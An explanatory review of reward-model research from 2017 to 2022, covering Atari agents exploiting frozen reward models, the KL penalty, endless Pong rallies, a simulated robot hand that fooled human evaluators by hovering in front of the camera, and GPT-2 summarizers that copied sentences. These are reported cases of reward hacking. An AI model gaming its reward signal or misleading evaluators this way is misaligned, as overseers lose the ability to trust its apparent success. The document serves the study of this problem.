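# Early experiments that measured the exploitation of learned reward models, 2017 to 2022

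## Reward models and how a policy can exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the behaviour of another AI system. Researchers train it on human comparisons, in which a person watches two short clips or reads two summaries and picks the better one. From many such choices, the network learns to predict which of two new examples people would prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries different behaviours and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned a high reward. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs, such as the picture on a game screen or a post to summarise, into actions or text.

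The policy trains on scores that estimate the true reward, which is the standard the researchers care about, such as the points scored in a game or a careful reader's opinion of a summary. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind several times found a policy earning high scores through behaviour that was poor by that standard. This is called exploitation of the reward model, or reward hacking. Overoptimization means training past the point where a higher score stops bringing a higher true reward.

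### Why researchers began to learn rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that turns what happened into a number. Somebody usually has to write this rule, and it is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

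Outside games, there is often no score to use as a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function. The researchers' test case was a backflip by a simulated robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a rather ugly flip, while about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, produced a more elegant one.

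Demonstrations can also convey a goal, but they need a demonstrator who can do the task, and nobody can easily show a many-jointed, non-human body how to move. A person could also reward each action directly, but deep reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Learning a reward function avoids both problems if people can judge a result that they could not produce. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note that yes-or-no questions can be an exception, because checking the bare answer can be as hard as answering.

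Researchers asked people to compare outputs because people give comparisons more consistently than ratings. In an earlier version of the work reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers, the people paid to judge the outputs, rate them from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed and they got used to its new output.

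### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicted. In the second, a program took pairs of one- to two-second clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a labeler, who chose the better clip, called a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared. The program discarded the pairs that couldn't be compared and stored the other judgments. In the third, the reward model trained on all the comparisons stored so far, and the policy continued training on the updated model's rewards.

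A labeler needed three to five seconds for an average pair, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the backflip experiment, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Needing so little feedback makes the method practical, but it also means that nearly all of the reward the policy trains on comes from the network's extrapolation to behaviour that no person has looked at.

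Online labels are comparisons of the current policy's behaviour collected throughout training. Researchers can instead collect the comparisons first, fit the reward model to them, and keep it frozen while the policy trains against it.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to language models, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) developed it further in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The policy is a language model, the input x is a text such as a Reddit post, and the output y is a summary. Labelers compare summaries of the same post. The reward model gives one score to the whole summary, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm trains the policy on that score. Ziegler and colleagues used online labels for their main summarization runs and found them hard to manage, because a fault in any part of the system stopped everything and poor labels could enter training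 before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out comparisons in large batches.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison contains no number, so the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The studies use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the predicted reward summed over clip A, and r(B) for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

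P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Elo chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose clip A has a predicted total reward of 1.2 and clip B has 0.2. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, so the chance that the person picks A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73 percent.

Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the recorded answers. The quantity it minimizes is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

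loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

Here μ represents the person's answer. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, and if they chose a tie, both are one half. In the example, choosing A adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss, and choosing B adds 1.31. Training on a choice of B therefore changes the network's scores much more.

People also sometimes pick the wrong clip even when the right one is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71 percent. No prediction can then rise above 95 percent, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the scores.

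The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so adding 5 to both does not change its predictions. The comparisons therefore don't fix a zero point, and a score of 3 means little unless one knows how the scores were normalized. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also treat the scale as arbitrary and reset the scores to a standard mean and spread every 100,000 steps. Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries average zero.

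### Why training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model learns from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of comparisons between behaviors that some policy produced. Its scores can be good for behaviors similar to many of those examples. For other behaviors it still returns a score, but nothing in the data makes that score match a person's judgment.

Errors of this kind matter more than they would if they affected the policy at random, because training moves the policy towards high scores, and a score can be high either because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overrates it. If 1,000 behaviours all have a true reward of zero, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the errors average out to roughly zero over the whole set. But the top-scoring behaviour will score about 3.2 on average, entirely because of error. In practice,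 errors are also larger for behaviour unlike the reward model's training data, so a policy under strong pressure to raise its score tends to move towards such behaviour.

This gets worse as the policy improves, because a reward model fitted to the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent then has to score behaviour that no labeler had seen when the model was fitted. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that when labeling stopped early, the reward model sometimes overestimated the reward for unfamiliar behaviour, and the agent learned strange habits, such as an endless rally in the game Pong.

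Collecting labels during training helps correct behaviour that the reward model overrates. When the policy starts doing something bad that scores well, clips of it appear in the comparisons, people reject them, and the score falls. Behaviour that the reward model underrates isn't corrected this way, because the policy stops producing it and labelers no longer see it. This lowers performance somewhat but doesn't lead to exploitation. If the reward model is frozen, neither kind of error is corrected.

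### What researchers expected before the experiments

The general worry is older than reward models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a textbook on learning from human feedback, credits this wording to a 1996 text by Hoskin.

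In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) applied Goodhart's law to machine learning with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot normally cleans more when it uses more bleach, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues expected learned reward functions to be vulnerable too, and warned that one could have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension" of a large space of inputs. They described the relation between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial, because the system keeps searching for weaknesses in a function that is usually fixed.

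One remedy they considered was to train a reward function in advance and then fix it, so that the agent could not influence it. They added that this prevents any further learning and might create other weaknesses, which fairly describes the trouble with a frozen reward model. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, went on to work on the 2017 experiments with learned rewards. The idea that a policy might exploit a reward model therefore predated those experiments, but they could provide evidence of whether it happened in practice, and how soon.

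### The KL penalty

In the language experiments the main restraint on exploitation is a term that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Call the starting model ρ and the policy π, and write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy produces text y in response to input x. The policy trains on the penalized reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

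where r is the reward model's score and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between policy and starting model. In plain words: draw texts from the policy, ask of each how many times likelier it has become than it was under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, offers a simple case. If one keeps drawing from the starting model until an output falls in some chosen set, the divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's original probability. Restricting a model to outputs that it used to produce one time in a hundred therefore costs 4.6 nats.

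Suppose one summary scores 2.0 and the policy has made it 148 times as likely as before, a logarithm of 5. A second summary scores 3.0, but the policy has made it 485 million times as likely, a logarithm of 20. A summary of fifty tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, reaches that figure if each token becomes about 1.5 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the penalized rewards are 1.5 and 1.0, so training favours the first summary. With β at 0.03, they are 1.85 and 2.4, so training favours the second. Ziegler and colleagues used both values of β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

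The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and discourages the policy from producing the same few outputs every time. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from books so that an automatic classifier would rate the result as positive. Without the penalty, the policy reached an average score of about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97 percent certainty of positive sentiment, but its continuations were nonsensical strings of repeated words.

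A penalty of this kind doesn't remove the reward model's errors, though. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximize the penalized reward exactly:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

At the optimum with β = 0.1, overrating a text by one point makes it exp(10), or about 22,000, times more probable relative to a correctly scored text. Training usually stops well short of this optimum. A later theoretical paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, finds that if very large errors are common enough ("heavy-tailed" errors), a policy can raise the reward model's score despite the penalty without gaining any true reward.

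### What a measurement of exploitation needs

To measure exploitation, researchers need the reward model's score, an independent standard to compare it with, and a way to vary the amount of optimization.

The reward model's score is easy to get, since the training program already computes it. On its own, the score is almost no evidence of quality, because the purpose of training is to raise it, and it rises whether the policy improves or exploits the reward model.

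The independent standard is harder to obtain. In games, the score can serve as one, because researchers can hide it from the agent and the reward model and check it afterwards. This is part of why Ibarz and colleagues worked with Atari. They could also have a program that knows the game score answer the comparisons in place of a person. These synthetic labels contain no human mistakes, so a gap between the reward model's score and the game score must come from how the reward model learned and generalized.

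Language tasks have no comparably clear measure of success. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that the method moved from control problems, where success has a clear meaning, to a domain where values are often vague. Summaries can be scored automatically with ROUGE, which counts the words and short runs of words that a summary shares with a reference summary. It is easy to compute but rough. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from their supervised models, which were trained only to imitate the reference summaries. On summaries from their model trained with human feedback, it agreed about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

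The remaining option is human evaluation, where the choice of judges matters. New judgments from the labelers who supplied the training comparisons can show that the reward model predicts their preferences badly, but not that the labelers themselves are wrong. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", since the policy has an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. OpenAI had encountered the problem in 2017, when a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluators thought it had succeeded.

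Even careful evaluation of a single trained policy can't show whether it was overoptimized. If its score is high and its quality low, it may have been good halfway through training and then got worse, which is overoptimization, or it may never have been good. To distinguish these cases, researchers need several policies trained under different amounts of optimization pressure. They can stop training at different times or change β, and on the language tasks they can use the KL divergence to compare how far each policy has moved from the starting model. It helps to measure the divergence itself, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from that model.

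Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers' preference for a policy's summaries first rose and then fell as the KL penalty was relaxed. Each point on such a curve requires another policy and another round of paid human judgments. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) described the effect as "frequently observed, but not carefully measured" and attributed the lack of careful measurement to the expense of collecting human preferences.

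## Atari agents measured against the hidden game score

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games in 2017, and Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine in 2018. In both studies the agents' only reward came from a reward model. The researchers hid the game score from the agents and treated it as the true reward.

### Hiding the score

The reward model takes the game screen, including the score, as its input, so it could have learned to read the digits and ignore the game. To prevent this, both teams covered the score with a black rectangle. Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the number of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro, where points build up with the car's speed.

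If play stops whenever the agent dies, the agent can learn something about its task even without a reward. Both teams therefore withheld the signals for a lost life and a finished game, so that the agent experienced one continuous episode while the game restarted in the background. When a program supplied the labels, it treated the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent could learn of this penalty only through the reward model.

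Labelers compared clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds of play. The contractors in the 2017 study first played each game for five minutes, then chose from each pair the clip in which "better things happen". In Pong, it was good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past the agent's own. The contractors were instructed to judge only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got into that position. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same rule.

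Many of the runs used synthetic labels instead of human ones. Synthetic labels cost almost nothing, so the researchers could usually run each condition that used them three times, but they ran each condition with human labels only once.

With only 3,300 synthetic labels, the 2017 agents matched or nearly matched agents trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. They improved substantially in Breakout and Space Invaders but never matched the agents trained on the real score. Agents trained on human labels often performed about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer synthetic labels.

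### Comparisons only from the start of training

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, changing or removing one component of their method at a time to see which ones mattered. On Atari they used 5,500 synthetic labels and averaged three runs for nearly every condition. One version picked clip pairs at random instead of choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Another used a single reward model instead of the average of three. They also tried dropping one of the methods that guard against overfitting, and giving the reward model the points in each clip instead of a comparison. Neither points nor comparisons were consistently better on Atari.

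The ablation relevant to exploitation changed only the timing of the comparisons. The program labeled 5,000 pairs at the beginning and none afterwards, so the reward model had almost as much data as in the full method, but all of it came from early play. Agents trained on this reward model performed poorly. The endless rallies in Pong arose in these runs, when the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

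Christiano and colleagues argue that an agent encounters new situations as it improves, so a reward model fitted to clips of its early play captures only part of the true reward. An agent that maximizes this part can behave bizarrely.

In Pong, the missing part was probably the value of winning a point. Early in training, the agent misses nearly every ball and hardly ever wins a point, so when two of its clips differ, it is usually because it lost a point in one of them. The reward model can learn from such pairs that letting the ball past is bad, but it gets little evidence that putting the ball past the opponent is good. An agent trained on this reward becomes good at returning the ball. Winning the point would then add little to its predicted reward, and the next serve would bring another chance to lose one, so the safest course is to keep the rally going. Christiano and colleagues don't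 spell out this explanation, but it fits their account.

A game of Pong runs to 21 points, and the agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's. A beginner finishes close to −21. In an endless rally, the score stays near where it was when the rally began, perhaps around 0 for an agent that has stopped losing points. The 2017 agent with 5,500 comparisons collected during training reached about 20, according to a comparison that Ibarz and colleagues published later. The early comparisons therefore taught the agent something useful, but its progress stopped halfway.

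A stalled score is weaker evidence of exploitation than a falling one. Christiano and colleagues also report only the game score for these runs, not the predicted reward, and say the endless rallies happened "sometimes" without giving a count.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The ablation shows only that comparisons of an agent's play early in training can fail to convey the whole game. A fixed reward model might still be good enough if its comparisons also covered skilled play, and the 2018 experiment tested a model of that kind.

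### New agents on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded several games, and the agent learned to imitate them before training on the reward model. The researchers kept six of the 2017 games and left out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents without demonstrations rarely do well because the games are hard to explore.

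The experiments started with ordinary online training, in 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. During each round, the reward model stayed fixed while the agent played and learned. The labeling program then compared clips drawn at random from that round, and the reward model trained again on all the comparisons so far. After 50 million steps, or about 39 days of continuous play, the reward model had received 6,800 comparisons. Of these, 500 came before the first round, and the rest arrived at a falling rate, which by the published schedule was roughly 50 a round at the start and 5 at the end.

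For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for another 50 million steps, with no further comparisons. If the reward model had captured the game, the new agent should have learned more easily than the original, because it had the finished reward model from its first step, while the original had spent much of its training on rougher versions.

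The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained online in any of the nine games. Its score did not collapse in BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest, but it did much worse than the online agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the predicted reward and the game score during training for these three games, and found that the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted.

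The curves for predicted reward and game score identify the failure as exploitation, because an agent that simply failed to learn would have had a low predicted reward as well. Bad luck does not explain why the predicted reward climbed as the score dropped. It could explain a lower score alone, since the best of several runs probably owes something to luck and a repeat would tend to score lower even with a perfect reward model.

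Ibarz and colleagues also tested online training against training on the real game score, using the same algorithm. These online runs used all 6,800 comparisons, plus extra ones in which a program marked the expert's clip as better than the agent's. The table lists the average scores from this test beside the outcome of the frozen-model experiment.

| Game | Score after online training with a reward model | Score after training on the real game score | New agent on a frozen reward model |
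|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | No collapse |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No collapse |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No collapse |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Much worse than online |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Much worse than online |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | No collapse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Much worse than online |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | No collapse |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No collapse |

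In Private Eye, training online with a reward model surprisingly produced a higher average score than training on the game's points, but a new agent could exploit a frozen reward model from the same game. A high score for an agent trained alongside a reward model is therefore poor evidence that the reward model is safe to reuse.

Scores on Seaquest did not collapse with a frozen reward model, but online agents scored only about 500, so there was little room for a visible drop. The player steers a submarine that must come up for air, and none of the agents learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to their own changes to the game. They had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and an agent that stayed underwater could make up for the penalty by using the extra time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also failed to convey how many more points the game awards for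 collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than for shooting.

### Why some games collapsed

All three collapses happened in the games that the researchers had added because they were hard to explore. Points are also rare in at least Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips contain no points, and the labeling program marks those pairs as ties. The reward model therefore learns less about what earns points from the same 6,800 comparisons than it would in a game like Breakout.

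Ibarz and colleagues also say that coarse short-term rewards make a reward model hackable in games where an agent can exploit imprecise timing. A comparison concerns the total reward over a whole clip, so it doesn't show which moment earned the points. In a hypothetical 25-step clip, an agent walks up to a key and takes it. A reward model that gives the reward for the approach fits this clip as well as one that gives it for taking the key. The two would also produce similar totals over long stretches of normal play, since an agent that approaches a key usually takes it. But an agent trained on the mistimed reward could repeatedly walk up to the key and back away, collecting predicted reward each time without scoring any points.

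An agent must also be able to trigger an error in order to exploit it. In their 2018 research agenda, which reprints one of the plots, Leike and colleagues compare reward hacking with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. An attacker can usually change an image at will, but an agent in a game can show the reward model only screens it can produce by playing. Two reward models with equally large errors may therefore differ in how far an agent can exploit them, depending on which screens it can produce.

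In Pong, a reward model fitted to early play led to endless rallies in the 2017 study, but the frozen reward model in the 2018 study, whose comparisons came from the whole of a successful run, led to no collapse. The comparison isn't controlled, because the 2018 agents also used a different learning algorithm and had demonstrations. Still, this difference would be expected if the main problem in Pong was that the early clips contained too little skilled play. Comparisons from a whole successful run weren't enough to prevent collapse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

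### How well online labels prevent exploitation

Ibarz and colleagues "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen". They take this to suggest that online feedback is effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games, because labelers can reject an exploit once it shows up in the clips.

Considerable evidence supports this. The online and frozen runs used the same games and number of training steps, and the frozen reward models came from successful runs. The difference was large in three games. The 2017 ablation, which used a different learning algorithm, also supports it.

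Ibarz and colleagues also observed exploitation during online training, when the game score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. Online labels corrected this exploitation but did not prevent it. In a simulator that only wastes training time, but outside one the bad behaviour would do its damage before the labels corrected it. Leike and colleagues therefore describe feedback on an agent's own behaviour as "only reactive". They argue that to prevent such behaviour, people would have to give feedback on situations the agent has not yet visited. A program could generate imagined scenes for people to judge, but these might leave out important details or make no sense to a person, so Leike and colleagues suggest that describing the situations in words may be more practical.

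Temporary drops in the game score also make it harder to decide when to stop training. The predicted reward rises during a drop, so a researcher without access to the game score would see apparent progress and might keep a policy that is exploiting the reward model.

How long a drop in score lasts depends partly on how quickly new labels arrive. Synthetic labels came at the end of every round, while people labeled clips about once every six hours, or about every 12 rounds (1.2 million steps). An agent that finds a loophole just after a labeling session can therefore exploit it for much longer when the labelers are human.

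The clips limit what a labeler can correct. In a 1.7-second clip of an endless Pong rally, the agent returns the ball and loses no point, so if both clips in a pair show a rally, the right answer is a tie. The labeler has reason to mark the rally as worse only when the other clip shows the agent winning a point, which the agent must still do occasionally. Online labels therefore work best while the agent still varies its play. Once the agent always uses the exploit, it is harder to correct because the comparisons no longer contain anything better.

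Training time also makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to the new labels. An online agent trains on each version of the reward model for 100,000 steps before the next version replaces it, while the new agent in the frozen experiment trained on one version for 50 million steps, 500 times as long. If some loopholes take more than 100,000 steps to find and master, changing the reward model that often would give the agent some protection even if the new comparisons contained no information about the exploit. Retraining the reward model at the same intervals on comparisons of some other agent's play would test this. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the protection comes from people, or a program, rejecting bad clips.

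The plots that show predicted reward diverging from game score also cover only one run for each of three games. They leave little doubt that an agent can exploit a frozen reward model, but they can't show how often this happens or how many steps it usually takes. The researchers froze only the best run's reward model in each game, so the experiment does not show how a typical reward model would have performed.

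The synthetic labels make the collapse on frozen reward models more convincing, because careless labelers could not have caused it. But they also gave online training an easier test than human labels would, because a person might mistake an exploit for good play and a program that reads the score never will. Some of the online runs with human labels got stuck in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", repetitive and fruitless behaviour that the labelers' own choices had encouraged.

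In these nine games, online training with accurate and frequent labels usually kept exploitation from lasting, but the evidence doesn't show that it prevented exploitation altogether. Leike and colleagues counted the Atari studies among a few signs that people can avoid exploitation in practice, but called the problem "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

### Training new agents on learned rewards

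McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) remark in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the frozen-model experiment takes up about half a page of the 2018 paper. They wanted to know what makes such failures more or less likely. Like Ibarz and colleagues, they trained an agent and a reward model together with online labels, froze the reward model, and trained new agents on it from scratch. They used simpler tasks than Atari, which let them repeat the procedure many times.

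One of these tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is based on its forward speed, minus a penalty for large movements. A program supplied 2,000 comparisons in 50 batches. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between batches, from one million to eight million steps in total. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each reward model, for a total of 50 new agents.

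The longer the original agent trained, the better it ran, but the less useful its reward model was for teaching new agents to run. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this is because of the clips used in the comparisons. When the original agent trained for eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed it running well. With one million steps, the clips were a more even mix of bad, middling and good running. A reward model trained mostly on good running may be good at distinguishing a fast stride from a slightly faster one, but give poor guidance to a robot that cannot yet run.

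A new HalfCheetah agent might earn a low true reward because it has exploited the reward model, or because the scores never led it towards running, which would be a different failure from the one in Hero or Private Eye. The final true reward alone doesn't show which happened, which is why the paired curves in the Atari study are useful. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same phenomenon causes the failures in both settings.

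Their second task gives a cleaner example of exploitation. A wall with a narrow gap divides a grid of 20 by 20 cells into an inside and an outside half. The true reward favours staying inside, and the original agents mostly did. The comparisons therefore contained little about the outside half, and a single neural network sometimes gave cells there a spuriously high reward. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions". They then computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward model directly, so poor results could not be due to a new agent failing to learn. Some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to zero.

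With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The networks learned from the same comparisons in the inside half and mostly agreed about it, while their errors about the outside half differed and partly cancelled out. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so a researcher who looked only at them would have concluded that it was useless.

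In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models. Ibarz and colleagues later used only one, so averaging might have removed some of the loopholes that their new agents found. Christiano and colleagues also kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the reward model would fit the agent's current behavior. If McKinney and colleagues are right about HalfCheetah, discarding early clips could make a reward model less suitable for training a new agent, even as it helps the current one. Neither Atari study tested these possibilities.

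Unlike in HalfCheetah, training the original agent for longer did not make the new policies noticeably worse in a smaller grid world, where the agent only had to reach one corner. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in large ones.

McKinney and colleagues used online labels for all of their reward models, yet new agents trained on those models could fail even when the original agents did well. An agent's success with online labels therefore doesn't show that its reward model will work for another agent. Online labels correct the errors that the current agent runs into, but not necessarily errors elsewhere, which the next agent may find. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward model works only for its original agent is learning a policy rather than a reward function. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to reuse the reward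 model with a more powerful learning algorithm, but not to someone who needs only the original agent.

A retraining test from 2025 gave better results with a different kind of reward model. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn only part of the reward from comparisons. They start with a human-written reward function that leads to bad behaviour when an agent maximizes it. In a traffic simulation, for example, rewarding cars' average speed can lead vehicles to block the ramps onto a highway. A neural network then learns a correction, which the method adds to the written reward.

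Each comparison pairs behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a separate reference policy. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, one can fix the ranking by raising the reward for the better behaviour or lowering the reward for the worse one. The method favours lowering the reward for the worse one, because agents seek out undeserved high rewards. The method also discourages corrections where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly.

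Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then took up the question McKinney and colleagues had raised. They trained new policies on the repaired reward functions, using different random seeds and training for longer than during the repair. The tasks were traffic control, choosing pandemic restrictions, and managing a patient's blood glucose, all in simulation and with synthetic preferences. In all three, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance, and longer training even improved the result in the pandemic task.

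In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran substantially longer than it had during the repair. This is overoptimization, because the new policy had been good and then got worse while the reward function stayed the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. This is easy in a simulator, but it removes one reason for wanting a reusable reward function, since a stronger agent may need longer training or may get further in the same number of steps.

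## Language models that learned what labelers would accept

People sometimes mistake bad behaviour for good, unlike the program that labeled clips in many of the Atari runs. When labelers keep making the same mistake, a reward model can predict their choices very well and still give high scores to bad behaviour. Collecting more of their labels doesn't help, because the new labels contain the same mistake.

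### A robot hand in front of the camera

In an early case, described in a 2017 OpenAI post, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object held its hand between the object and the camera. A flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look almost the same as a hand around it. If labelers can't tell the two apart, their choices won't teach the reward model to score them differently. Moving a hand to the right part of the picture is also easier than closing it around something, so a policy will probably learn to do that first.

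The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They didn't change the learning method. The post has a single animation and no information on how often this happened, so it is evidence that a policy can exploit human judges, but not of how common the problem was.

### Summaries made of copied sentences

Labelers on a written task usually have everything they need to judge it well, but reading it takes time. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019, when they trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, on human preferences.

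Labelers from the data company Scale AI read a text with four possible outputs and picked the best one, which provided more information per reading than a choice between two. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to four options. The predicted probability that a person picks an output is exp(r), where r is the reward model's score for that output, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. If one output scores 1 and the others score 0, the reward model predicts that people will pick the first 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random choice.

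In the two style tasks, the policy had to continue a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive way, and 5,000 labels were enough to train it. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Labels collected during training were no better for these tasks than labels collected beforehand.

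Summarization was harder. The researchers used the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts with summaries by the posters, and the CNN/Daily Mail dataset of news articles. Their main runs each used 60,000 labels, collected online. They trained the first reward model on labels for GPT-2's summaries, then retrained it 19 times as they collected labels for summaries from the changing policy. A separate offline run also used 60,000 labels, all for summaries from the original GPT-2.

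The resulting policy copied most of its sentences unchanged from the source, about 71 percent in its TL;DR summaries and 98 percent in its news summaries, although nothing in the model's design favoured copying. The table compares this policy with the alternatives, using the copying rates from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work. Each cell lists the TL;DR figure first and the CNN/Daily Mail figure second.

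| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries out of 30 | How often labelers preferred the feedback-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised model, trained to imitate reference summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised model, then trained with feedback | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 1% / 3% | Not tested | 96% / 84% |
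| First three sentences of the text | All | Not tested | 45% / 40% |
| Feedback-trained policy | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | n/a |

For the preference figures, three labelers judged each of 1,024 texts and the majority decided. The researchers checked accuracy themselves, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported everything in it.

The labelers preferred summaries from the feedback-trained policy, a fairly small language model, to human-written ones by a wide margin. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text, which a program of a few lines can extract, to the policy's summaries. The ROUGE ranking differed from the labelers', with the policy below the supervised model on both datasets.

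The policies copied selectively. News summaries began with the article's first three words 78 percent of the time, but only 1.4 percent when the article opened with an uninformative phrase and a colon. On Reddit, the rate fell from 28 percent to 0.2 percent when the post started with a word like "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues therefore call the policies "smart copiers". They add that this selectivity may not come from the reward model, since the original GPT-2 skipped such openings too.

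### Why the policy copied

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had written instructions to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but the instructions did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any training with feedback. Those copied summaries were usually true, so labelers picked them and training made copying more common. The models that paraphrased more did it badly, swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into false ones. A labeler who cared only about truth would have had good reason to prefer the copies, and training on those choices would produce a dull policy that had learned to follow the instructions.

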